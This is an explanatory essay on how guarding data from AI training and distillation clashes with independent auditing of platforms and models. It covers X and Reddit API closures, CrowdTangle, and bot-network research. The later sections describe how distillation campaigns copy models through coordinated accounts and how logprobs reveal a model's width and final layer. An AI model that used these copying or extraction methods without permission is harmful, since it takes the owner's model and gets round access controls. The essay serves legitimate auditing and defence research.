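# The conflict between guarding training data and allowing independent oversight

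## Why the same data serves AI training and outside scrutiny

Independent oversight of a platform or an AI model means that people its owner does not control, such as academics, journalists, nonprofit evaluators and regulators, can check it. They need data that the owner holds. They have to read many posts to find out whether a social network spreads a false story, and examine a model's answers to coding requests to find out whether it writes safe code. AI developers want the same posts and answers to train models. As that use has become more valuable, owners have charged for both and limited access to them, and the limits usually affect people who study the data as well as those who copy it.

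### Posts, answers and how outsiders get them

Posts are the text, comments, pictures and videos that users publish on a platform, together with details such as the time, the author and the number of likes. An outsider can collect them either through an application programming interface (API) or by scraping. An API lets software request data from a platform, within limits that the platform sets. Scraping is the automated collection of what a website shows to visitors. Scrapers tend to break whenever the site changes its layout, and many platforms forbid them in the terms of service, the contract that each user accepts.

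AI companies also run APIs, through which a program sends a model a request, or prompt, and receives an answer. Many recent models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that leads up to the final answer, and the company can return all of it, a summary, or none of it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) adds that an API may also return the model's calls to other software tools, as well as logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next pieces of text.

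All of this is black-box access, in which the user can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the user inspect the model's internals, including its weights (the billions of numbers set by training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing a particular input).

### How posts and answers become training material

Posts enter a model mostly through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The developer gathers text from websites, books and platforms, removes duplicates and junk, and splits the rest into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. After repeating this over trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any kind of text.

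Forum threads are good material for AI training because they contain questions with answers and votes that rank the answers. In *The Accountability Paradox*, a study of data access at X (formerly Twitter), Reddit, TikTok and Meta, Burnat and Davidson (2026) call social media platforms critical sources of training data and mention that Reddit has a commercial data-sharing arrangement with OpenAI. They also point out that models inherit the biases of the posts they learn from. A researcher who wants to trace a model's bias to its origin may therefore need the posts as well as the model.

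Model answers become training material through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the term traditionally meant training the student on the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible outputs, which carries more information than the single correct answer. Companies that sell access to their models rarely expose that distribution now, so a developer instead collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, saves the replies, discards the poor ones, and trains the student to predict the rest token by token, much as in pretraining. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the developer can target particular skills by choosing the prompts. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts so that further training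 rewards the better ones.

AI companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is about copying without permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, uses the term "adversarial distillation" for the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. Distillation uses large amounts of data. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the makers of the open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of example answers for one stage of its training. A developer could build such a dataset from the outputs of a teacher, the model being distilled. By that standard, 150,000 exchanges with a teacher are a small experiment.

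### How the same material serves as evidence

Outsiders use this material for audits, which check whether a system does what its owner says, and for misuse monitoring, which tries to identify who is using the system to do harm.

A platform's auditor might compare the published rules on banned content with what the platform removes. During the 2023 war between Israel and Hamas, Human Rights Watch documented that Meta's moderation suppressed Palestinian posts. Burnat and Davidson recount that Human Rights Watch had to rely on reports from users because no API gives researchers the removed posts. It is easier to start auditing a model, because many tests need only black-box access. An external evaluator sends the model a fixed set of tasks, scores the answers and compares the result with the developer's claims. It can also send the same request twice with one detail changed, such as the name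 on a job application, and see whether the answer changes.

Posts are limited as evidence because they show what people wrote but not who saw it, which is what an auditor of a recommendation algorithm most wants to know. Burnat and Davidson list the finding that Twitter's algorithm amplified partisan content among the achievements of independent data access. This is a weak example because the finding came from a 2022 study by Huszár and colleagues, several of whom worked at Twitter, and the study relied on a randomised experiment that the company had run.

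Monitoring for misuse requires records of what other people did, preferably soon after they did it. Burnat and Davidson cite the "Boogaloo" movement, whose members used Facebook, Reddit and YouTube in 2020 to plan armed protests. Investigators could piece together the coordination only afterwards, using subpoenas. In written testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) lists cyberattacks, scams and the generation of child sexual abuse material among common types of AI misuse. She describes the leading companies' monitoring as many-layered, with mixed success, and says they have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

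It is much harder for outsiders to watch for misuse of AI models than for misuse of platforms. Posts are often public, but only the user and the companies that carry the exchange can see a model's answer. Some misuse becomes visible later, when a scammer or propagandist posts AI-written text on a platform, so a platform that restricts access to its data also makes it harder to find out what people do with AI models.

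### Why auditor and copier look alike

Suppose a researcher and a data broker, which collects data to resell, use the same search terms to download the same million posts from X. Burnat and Davidson report that a million posts a month cost $5,000 under the prices X introduced in 2023. The researcher counts how often a false claim about a vaccine appears and which accounts repeat it, while the broker sells the file to an AI developer. X's server logs need not differ between the two. The price doesn't separate them by purpose either, and it may deter the researcher more, because the broker can recover the $5,000 from its buyers and the researcher has nothing to sell.

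Testing a model can produce the same data that a rival would use for training. Suppose an evaluator and a rival lab each send a model the same 10,000 coding tasks. Each gets back 10,000 programs and runs them to see which work. If 7,200 do, the evaluator publishes a score of 72 percent, while the rival trains its own model on the working programs. Their actions differ only after the last answer has arrived, on their own computers, where the model's owner cannot look.

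*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes several ways to copy a model, including asking it to critique a piece of reasoning and asking it to explain in full how it grades other models' answers. The Forum acknowledges that people may use every one of these methods for benign reasons, which makes copying hard to detect. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a model grades fairly would ask for the same kind of explanation.

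Companies therefore look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of copying its model Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A typical prompt it reproduces asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Such a prompt looks harmless on its own, but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variants, all aimed at one narrow skill. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, likewise treats protecting single requests and investigating coordinated campaigns as separate tasks.

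Anthropic names three hallmarks of copying: huge volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content of high value for training. An audit can share the last two, because a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, is repetitive by design, and evaluators tend to test the skills that matter most. That leaves only volume to distinguish auditing from copying. Interconnects assumes between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens for each exchange in the campaigns that Anthropic described. At that length, ten thousand coding tasks would yield 100 to 250 million tokens, about one percent of the Olmo 3 dataset, so a single test run is far smaller than a serious training set. But evaluators often repeat each task to see how much the answers vary, and running each task fifteen times would bring the total to 150,000 exchanges, the number Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, one of the three labs it accused.

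Fraudulent accounts are a better sign of copying than the prompts are, but an honest auditor can also have a reason to stay anonymous. A company that knows who is testing it could treat that tester better than its ordinary customers. Identity checks therefore work best for audits that remain valid when the company knows it is being tested.

A second difficulty is that data can be copied again once its owner has handed it over, even if identification is perfect. In the best-known case, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected Facebook profiles through a quiz app and passed them to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Burnat and Davidson, who argue for much wider research access, accept that the scandal showed real risks in loosely controlled data. Good scientific practice adds to the problem, because researchers share their datasets so that others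 can repeat the analysis. An evaluator who publishes a model's full answers for that reason also makes them available to any lab that wants to train on them.

Copiers and auditors need different levels of access to a model. A copier can do useful work from outside, and Sokhansanj writes that the model is still a black box to a distiller. Black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, according to a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues that Burnat and Davidson cite. An owner who limits the model's outputs leaves auditors with even less evidence, when they already had too little. The obvious remedy is to give auditors a copy of the weights, but that would give away the model itself.

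The two uses conflict most directly over the chain of thought. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which student models trained on a model's exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries of it. O'Shei objects that users need the same text because it is often the first sign that an AI agent working on its own has gone wrong.

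### Other reasons for closing access

Training data is valuable, so an owner may restrict access in order to sell it or keep it from competitors. Owners have other reasons too, and one restriction can serve several of them. For example, Libon and colleagues mention that companies summarise a model's reasoning both to reduce delay and to make copying harder. An outsider who sees only the summary cannot tell which reason mattered more.

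Platforms most readily cite privacy as their reason for restricting researchers' access. Posts can reveal a person's health, politics or whereabouts, and the author may later want to delete them. But if privacy were the main concern, paying partners would probably face limits similar to those on researchers. Burnat and Davidson found extensive commercial access at all four platforms they studied closely, and conclude that the privacy argument serves mostly as a "rhetorical shield". Platforms answer that contracts bind their commercial partners. Universities also sign data agreements, so this answer supports vetting researchers more than excluding them.

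Bulk downloads cost a platform money to serve, which would justify charging a price near that cost for an API that was free. Server cost explains much less about why an AI company would restrict access if it already charges for every token, because an evaluator who collects ten thousand answers pays for them like any other customer.

AI companies put most weight on security. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that copied models come close to the best ones in ability but reach the public without comparable safeguards, which could help people do harm in biology and cybersecurity. This rationale is hard for an outsider to assess because a defence against copying protects dangerous and profitable skills alike. Sources also disagree about how much copying adds to the danger. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale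 Distillation Campaigns …* (2026), a joint advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, calls such copying the core of the accused companies' strategy. Sokhansanj thinks nobody yet knows enough to say, and notes that DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models despite having by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's account.

Companies may also restrict access to data to avoid embarrassment, though none will give that as a reason. Documents leaked in 2021 showed that Instagram's own researchers had found that the app worsened body-image problems for one in three of the teenage girls who already had them. Outsiders had no API to measure this. The leak proves that a platform can have something to hide, but not that Instagram limited access in order to hide it. A demand to review research before publication would be stronger evidence of that motive, because the researcher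 already has the data by then and the review does little to prevent copying, though it might catch a privacy slip. Burnat and Davidson found reports of such conditions in Reddit's programme for researchers, but not enough public documentation to confirm that they apply to everyone.

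## How platforms closed their data and what research this stopped

How far the value of training data explains these closures is easier to judge case by case, from what each company said at the time and did next. For years, outsiders studied Twitter (now X) more than any other platform, largely because it gave them so much data for free. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) tested the API that Twitter opened to academics in 2021, and reports that it allowed complex searches of any period back to the first tweets in 2006. Twitter ended that access in 2023, the same year Reddit began charging for data access, and Meta shut its main monitoring tool in 2024. The value of training data explains Reddit's decisions best and Meta's worst.

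### X's price for a post

In February 2023, Twitter told researchers by email that it would end free academic access, Dang reported for Reuters. Until then, they could collect about 10 million tweets a month. Under the new prices, $100 a month bought 10,000 tweets, and Nieman Lab reported that plans for large customers ran from $42,000 to $210,000 a month. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) records that the smallest plan later rose to $200 for 15,000 tweets.

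In February 2026 X began charging for each post instead of a flat monthly fee. Only public-utility apps keep free access, and other active users of the free plan got a single $10 voucher, according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026). In July 2026 X's *Usage and Billing* page set a cap of two million posts a month for customers who pay per post. Blotato, a software vendor, has since put the cap at three million. Another vendor, OpenTweet, puts the price at about half a cent for each post read.

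| Plan | Posts a month | Price a month | Price per 1,000 posts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic access, until 2023 | about 10 million | free | free | Dang |
| Smallest plan, 2023 | 10,000 | $100 | $10 | Burnat and Davidson |
| Smallest plan, later | 15,000 | $200 | $13.33 | *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* |
| Middle plan, from 2023 | 1 million | $5,000 | $5 | Burnat and Davidson |
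| Pay-per-use, 2026 | up to 2 million | by use | about $5 | X, OpenTweet |

Small projects have gained from the latest change, because 10,000 posts now cost about $50, but large ones have not. The 10 million posts that an academic could once get free each month would cost about $50,000, and the cap rules out buying that many without an enterprise contract. X's developer terms of April 2026, quoted in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026), offer pay-per-use to hobbyists, prototypes and small applications, a list that omits academic research.

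Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter in October 2022, said he was ending free access because of bots. He said that scammers and opinion manipulators were abusing the free API, and that a fee of about $100 a month with an identity check would stop most of it. That does not explain why academics lost their access. They already had to give details of their university and project when they applied, and they used the API to read posts, not to publish them as bots do. Prospect gives a simpler motive, which is that Twitter was looking for new revenue. The company needed it. Digital Watch's *X policies challenge social media researchers* reports that in every month after Musk took over, Twitter's US advertising revenue was at least 55 percent lower than a year earlier.

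AI played some part in Twitter's decision to restrict its data. Musk wrote in December 2022 that he had paused OpenAI's access to the data, and in July 2023 he blamed scraping by AI companies when he limited how many posts each user could read. But the company's developer agreement did not explicitly ban training AI models on posts until June 2025, more than two years after the free API closed. If AI training had been the main worry in early 2023, a ban in the contract would have been the simplest first step.

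### Reddit's move from open data to paying partners

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, was open about AI from the start, telling *The New York Times* in April 2023 that Reddit's collection of posts was valuable and that the company did not need to give that value to some of the world's largest companies for free. Reddit began charging $0.24 per 1,000 API calls in July, and moderators closed more than 8,500 communities in protest.

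Burnat and Davidson's estimate that a typical research project would pay about $12,000 a year is probably far too high. They assume 50 million calls a year, but their comparison of the platforms lists a free allowance of 100 calls a minute, which would let a program running continuously make over 52 million calls a year. Since one call can return up to 100 posts, most academics whose work counted as non-commercial could have carried on without paying.

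The loss of Pushshift did more damage. Pushshift was an independent archive of nearly every public Reddit post and comment, and researchers could download whole months at a time. Reddit's API can't replace it because the API shows only about the newest thousand posts in any list, so researchers who rely on it have to record posts as they appear. Reddit withdrew Pushshift's access in 2023 and later let only moderators use the service. AI developers had also been using the archive; Meta, for example, trained its 2022 language model OPT partly on it. As long as anyone could download the files, Reddit couldn't charge AI companies for them while leaving academics' access unchanged.

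Reddit then sold licences to the posts. Google reportedly pays $60 million a year under a 2024 deal, and OpenAI signed a similar deal later that year (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). Licensing remains a small part of Reddit's business. In the third quarter of 2026, Reddit earned $847 million from advertising and $48 million from everything else, including licensing.

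In autumn 2026 Reddit announced much tighter limits. It set 13 November as the last day for RSS feeds, which let any program read a community's newest posts without logging in. According to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026), Reddit stopped taking new requests for API access on 31 October, will start removing unregistered users on 12 January 2027, and will close all remaining public access in March. Only eight weeks before the announcement, the company had promised to keep supporting limited public access.

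Constantin (2026) reports in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* that more than 14,000 apps and bots had registered to move to Reddit's developer platform by the end of September. The platform suits moderation bots, which act inside a community, but academics need to take data out. Rijo counts academics among the groups that must now either move to the platform or hold a paid agreement. Reddit's existing data deals continue, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026).

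Reddit blames scraping for the end of RSS, which is plausible because a feed is very easy to scrape. It has more mixed motives for its next step, announced on 29 October, of becoming a mainly logged-in site. Nearly 59 percent of its daily users were logged out at the time (Oberoi, 2026, *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*). Logged-out visitors will still be able to read the homepage and any page they reach from a search engine or a shared link, and the first tests take place outside the United States.

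Huffman gave Fischer three reasons: a better experience for users, more advertising revenue and less scraping. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, believes only two of them and attributes the change to shareholder pressure. The advertising motive would be enough to explain the change without AI. Logged-in users are about five times as engaged as logged-out ones, and the app and logged-in users bring in over 80 percent of Reddit's income. Reddit also says that most unauthorised scraping takes place on pages visitors can read without an account, so a login requirement would make copying harder too.

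Some paying customers are losing data too. From 28 August, Brandwatch (2026), which sells social media monitoring to companies, cut the Reddit history it offers to 13 months. Reddit seems to be separating a few large licensees from everyone else, including smaller businesses, which complicates Burnat and Davidson's picture of commercial partners with extensive access and researchers with little.

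### CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle was a tool for tracking how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook bought it in 2016 and made it free for journalists and researchers. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Burnat and Davidson link the closure to Meta's AI launches, but the tool's history fits a different explanation.

In 2020 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, used CrowdTangle to publish daily lists of the Facebook links with the most engagement. Right-wing commentators dominated the lists. Roose reported in July 2021 that Facebook's executives had argued over the bad press from the lists, and that the company had already broken up the CrowdTangle team. Facebook objected that the tool counted likes, comments and shares, which don't show how many people saw a post. CrowdTangle stopped accepting new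 users in January 2022. This was before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the market for training data grew rapidly.

Facebook's objection had some merit, and the replacement, the Meta Content Library, partly addresses it by including view counts and comments, which CrowdTangle lacked. Meta said in 2024 that it wanted to focus on this newer tool, which would also help it meet new legal duties to share data. But Tech Policy Press' *The future of platform research depends on collective action* notes that the library has tighter restrictions and no real-time tracking. Commercial newsrooms, whose reports had embarrassed Facebook, do not qualify for access.

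Privacy is a weak explanation for why Meta closed CrowdTangle, since the tool covered only public posts. Meta trains its own models on public posts and would benefit from keeping them from rivals, but that motive became important only after the company had begun winding down the tool. Concern about reputation fits the timing better, although the evidence comes from reporting on internal arguments, not from any decision Meta has published.

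### Contracts, crawlers and archives

When a platform closes its API, researchers are left with scraping, which platforms ban in their terms of service. X's terms have forbidden scraping without written consent since September 2023. Since November 2024, they have also set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views more than a million in a day. That comes to 1.5 cents a post, three times the current API price. Such a clause deters academics more than data thieves, because academics publish their methods under their own names and their universities can be sued. Anonymous scrapers are hard to find.

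Websites can also turn away crawlers, the programs that collect pages in bulk. They usually do this with robots.txt, a public file that lists which crawlers should stay out of which pages. Compliance is voluntary, though a site can also block a crawler's network addresses. Because the file lists crawlers individually, a newspaper could in principle refuse OpenAI and admit a university. But some crawlers serve both AI developers and academics. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes regular copies of much of the web, which both use, the developers for pretraining and the academics for research.

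The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that traces where training data comes from, measured these restrictions in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). It tracked the rules of 14,000 web domains that supply three large training datasets over time. One of these, C4, is a filtered copy of Common Crawl. By 2024, robots.txt files put about 5 percent of C4's text fully off limits, including at least 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Most of these robots.txt restrictions had appeared within a year. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4.

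These figures are more than two years old, and they count the restrictions site owners requested, not the data crawlers failed to collect. Still, there is stronger evidence that AI prompted these restrictions than there is for X's. Many of the new rules name AI companies' crawlers, and the rules multiplied after August 2023, when OpenAI published its crawler's name and told site owners how to refuse it.

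Platforms and publishers have also restricted the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library whose Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages. In August 2025 Reddit limited the Archive to its homepage, saying that AI companies had been scraping Reddit posts from the Wayback Machine. *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* have limited the Archive for similar reasons. Auditors use these copies to prove what a company's policy said last year, or what a post said before its author deleted it. Nobody can make these copies later, so each month of blocking leaves a permanent gap in the record.

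### Does the timing point to AI?

Burnat and Davidson argue that platforms close access as they deploy more AI. They pair eight AI launches between 2018 and 2024 with changes in data access and find that the two always came within six months of each other. They call this a correlation, but the pairings are weak.

Three of the eight supposed closures weren't closures. TikTok had no research API to close in 2019 and launched one in 2023, and Twitter opened its academic programme in 2021. The end of X's free API in 2023 is paired with the arrival of the chatbot Grok, with a stated gap of under three months. X closed the API in February, and Grok appeared nine months later, in November. CrowdTangle's end is counted twice, once when it was announced and once when it happened. The Cambridge Analytica scandal is enough to explain Meta's restrictions of 2018. For Reddit, the words of its chief executive,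 Steve Huffman, are better evidence than any date. Large platforms also announce AI features so often that almost any decision would fall within six months of one.

### The projects that researchers lost

The best count of lost research is a September 2023 survey of 167 academic and civil society researchers, which the Coalition for Independent Technology Research conducted at the request of Reuters. Digital Watch reports that 30 projects were cancelled, 47 stalled, and 27 researchers moved to another platform. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an interview with one of the survey's authors, about half the respondents worried about legal action by X, which had sued a nonprofit critic that July.

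The survey shows that the closure stopped research, but it can't show what share, because the Coalition campaigns for data access and researchers who had lost a project had more reason to answer. The survey also doesn't cover studies that nobody started because the data was no longer available. Reddit was by far the most popular choice among researchers who planned to move to another platform, so some of them may now lose access to their data a second time.

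*Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy*, one of the interrupted projects, examined whether Twitter enforced its own rules on advertisements. The researchers identified advertisements by an API label that showed which application had sent each tweet. While they were collecting data, Twitter removed the label and ended their free access. With a larger budget they could have paid for access, but that would not have restored the label.

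Burnat and Davidson name three remaining blind spots: how far algorithms amplify a post, which posts moderators remove, and how campaigns spread across several platforms. Only the third clearly results from the closures. The old Twitter API did not show how the recommendation algorithm ranked posts. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* warned in 2022 that when Twitter banned an account, it also withdrew that account's public data from the API. Restoring the access of 2022 would therefore leave the first two blind spots largely unchanged.

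### Why bot networks are harder to find

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) shows what researchers could do in the last months of free access to Twitter's data. Yang and Menczer suspected that some Twitter bots were using ChatGPT to write their posts. When ChatGPT refuses a request, it often describes itself as an AI language model, and a bot's operator may post the refusal by mistake. They searched nearly seven months of Twitter's archive for that phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

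The team checked a sample of 100 of these accounts by hand and found that 76 probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. But some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. The team then collected every account that linked to any of the three and found 1,140 that appeared to belong to one network, which mostly promoted cryptocurrency.

Tools that assessed accounts one at a time failed on this network. Botometer, a widely used bot detector built at Menczer's university, rated nearly all of the accounts as human. A text classifier from OpenAI did well when the researchers tested it on an equal mix of these bots and known humans. But it flagged 815 of 1,986 random accounts, and when the researchers checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, they found only a few that looked suspicious. The bots' coordination exposed the network. They followed one another in a dense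 cluster, and any two of them were over ten times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two ordinary accounts that had posted the same phrase. Detecting this coordination requires follower lists and posts from thousands of accounts at once.

The price of data now seems unlikely to prevent a repeat of Yang and Menczer's analysis, although they feared that the end of free access might make one impossible. They collected up to 200 tweets from each bot and from each of 7,972 comparison accounts, or at most about 1.8 million tweets. At half a cent each, these would cost roughly $9,200, plus whatever X charges for follower lists, and would fit within one month's cap. An exact repeat is harder, because the API no longer provides tweets from any accounts that X has since banned. The researchers did publish their dataset and link to Wayback Machine copies of the three websites.

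Monitoring that starts without a specific lead has suffered more. Twitter also used to offer a free 1 percent sample of all tweets, which yielded at least ten times as many as the academic API allowed. Buying 100 million posts a month would cost $500,000 at today's per-post price, and the cap doesn't allow that many. Bot detectors also need a steady supply of new examples. Botometer stopped working when it lost the API, and *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) concludes that nobody can reliably verify detection tools for X without current data. Botometer's failure on the 2023 network suggests that the old version would be of little use now, and its makers can't retrain it on newer bots.

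Menczer warns in Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026) that AI agents can now run large numbers of coordinated accounts that adapt to the people they talk to, and says that researchers no longer have the data to detect these accounts. The operators are also unlikely to keep posting ChatGPT's refusals by mistake, so researchers will probably have no telltale phrase to search for when looking for the next such network.

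### What researchers use instead

Some platforms now run official research programmes. Burnat and Davidson compared what four of them offered by the end of 2024 with eight provisions on data access in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Two coders read the platforms' documents and rated each provision on a scale from 100 for full compliance to minus 25 for a policy that contradicts the law. Averaging those ratings gives about 59 for Reddit and Meta, 16 for X and 13 for TikTok. The provisions do not apply to Reddit. The coders initially agreed on a respectable 78 percent of the ratings, but they judged published rules and did not apply for access themselves.

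X scores badly partly because it has no research programme. It announced one in January 2024 but had released no details by the end of that year. TikTok asks researchers to submit each project for approval, and Burnat and Davidson observe that the approved projects mostly concern users' behaviour or the platform's benefits. This could mean TikTok turns critics away or critics don't apply.

Accounts of Reddit's programme conflict. OpenMined, which built the programme with Reddit, reports in *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* that it has dozens of participants, who study topics including political discussion, health information and AI-generated posts. Snurb (2025), in *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data*, reports that a researcher who works on Reddit data complained at a conference in October 2025 that the promised programme had failed to materialise. These accounts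 could both be accurate if the programme is a small trial that most applicants never get into. Burnat and Davidson found that Reddit had approved about 34 percent of the applications whose outcome they could trace, but they warn that the sample is incomplete and not random.

Data donation does not require the platform's permission. Volunteers download a copy of their own data, which European privacy law entitles them to, and pass it to a researcher. Depending on the platform, the copy may list the videos they watched or the advertisements they saw, so it can show what reached a particular user, which the old APIs could not. CJR's interviewee sees the method as growing and considers consent an advantage. Its weakness is the sample, because few people will go to the trouble, those who do may differ from everyone else, and people who run bot networks will not donate their records.

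Test accounts suit experiments on recommendation algorithms. A researcher opens several accounts that differ in one respect, such as the stated age, has each watch the same videos, and records what the platform suggests next. Because everything else is equal, a consistent difference in the suggestions points to the algorithm. But a scripted account doesn't behave like a person, so the experiment shows what the algorithm can do, not how often it does so with real users. Platforms also tend to forbid fake accounts, and they have good reason to look for them, because fifty accounts run by one researcher's script look much like a small bot network.

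## Token probabilities: what they give a copier and an auditor

AI companies also restrict data, including the token probabilities that some APIs return with the text as logprobs. With these, a copier or an auditor can learn from a single request what would otherwise take thousands of samples.

### From scores to probabilities

A model has a fixed vocabulary, which for GPT-4 contains about 100,000 tokens. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

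p(i) = e^z(i) / (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(v))

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, v is the size of the vocabulary, and e is about 2.718. Raising e to the power of a logit always gives a positive number, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one token's logit is a point higher than another's, the token is about 2.718 times as likely. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The model then usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities.

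A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, a probability of 1 in 2 has a logprob of about −0.69, and a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a logprob of about −9.2. The logprob of a passage is the sum of the logprobs of its tokens.

In *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide for Google's developers, Dong (2025) gives an example in which Gemini classifies a lukewarm comment about a restaurant. The last two columns below follow from Dong's logprobs.

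| Token | Logprob | Probability | Expected number in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −0.0214 | 97.9% | 979 |
| Positive | −4.8219 | 0.8% | 8 |
| Negative | −5.6293 | 0.4% | 4 |

The remaining 1 percent or so belongs to other tokens.

### What a copier gains

Suppose a copier sends this request once and trains a student model on the reply, which will almost certainly be "Neutral". Training on that one word makes "Neutral" more likely and every other token less likely, so the student learns nothing about whether "Positive" would have been a better second choice than "Negative" or "banana". If the copier also has the logprobs, it can train the student to match all three of the teacher's probabilities. The student then learns to give "Positive" more than twice the probability of "Negative", which reflects the comment's slight lean towards praise. A copier with only text would need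 about 2,000 answers to be reasonably sure of that order, of which only about 16 would be "Positive" and 7 "Negative".

With enough samples, the student would learn the same probabilities from the text alone. The training program minimises cross-entropy, which is the sum of −p(i) × log q(i) over all tokens, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. With a single sampled word, the program treats that word's p as 1 and all the others as 0. Averaged over many samples, the result approaches the sum computed from the full distribution. With logprobs, the copier therefore needs fewer requests, and the reduction is largest where the teacher gives several continuations substantial probability.

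Logprobs can also carry information unrelated to the answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examined models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. The two highest logits contained information that properly affected the answer, such as how noisy the image was. Larger sets of top logits also revealed features of the image that were irrelevant to the question, and a student model trained to match those logits picks up the same features. The paper warns that logits could leak sensitive details from a user's picture in the same way.

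Two practical problems make logprobs less useful to a rival. APIs that offer them usually return at most 20 per position, although these tend to cover nearly all the probability. The rival's model also probably divides text into different tokens, so it cannot be trained directly on the teacher's probabilities. Withholding logprobs makes copying more expensive but does not stop it, because copiers can work from text alone, as they seem to have done in the campaigns against Claude that Anthropic described.

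### How the outputs reveal a model's width

In March 2024, two teams showed that logprobs can also expose part of the model itself. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024) and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024) independently found the same weakness, which lies in the last step of almost every language model.

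Just before that step, the model has condensed everything it has worked out about the text into a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. The number d is the model's width, which usually runs to thousands. The model then multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns:

z = W h

Every list of logits z is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns. The lists span at most d dimensions no matter how many prompts a user sends, even though each list contains about 100,000 numbers.

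If a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of two, each output is a point in three-dimensional space, but W can only produce points on one plane through the origin. Two outputs that point in different directions determine this plane, and any further output is a combination of those two. Someone who sees that all the outputs lie on this plane can conclude that the width is two without seeing W or h.

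With a real model, the observer likewise collects outputs until new ones stop adding dimensions, then counts the independent ones. Softmax does not hide this number, because logprobs are just the logits with one constant subtracted from each entry. Rounding errors make the count slightly inexact, so both teams computed singular values, which measure how far the outputs spread in each direction, and looked for a sudden drop. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models, the result was within one of the true width for five. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model uses only 757 directions at its normal precision.

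With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then tested five of its commercial models. For two older models, ada and babbage, they found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 and extracted the whole last matrix of both for under $20. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for that model. They measured a width of 4,600 to 4,650 but guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because widths are often powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the count. Most models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many at a time.

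If those guesses are right, the last matrix holds about 410 million numbers, or 6 percent of the model. A copier cannot recover those numbers exactly from the outputs, because replacing W with WG and h with G⁻¹h, where G is any invertible d × d matrix, leaves the outputs unchanged. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) has since shown that outputs can also reveal a narrow layer just below the last one, but that is still far from copying a model.

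The two teams disagreed about what companies should do. Finlayson and colleagues saw no need for companies to change their APIs and considered the leak useful for holding them to account. The space that a model's outputs span works as a signature, since it changes whenever W changes. If the logits change but the space stays the same, the company has probably altered a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the company has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. An auditor could also catch a company selling somebody else's open model under its own name.

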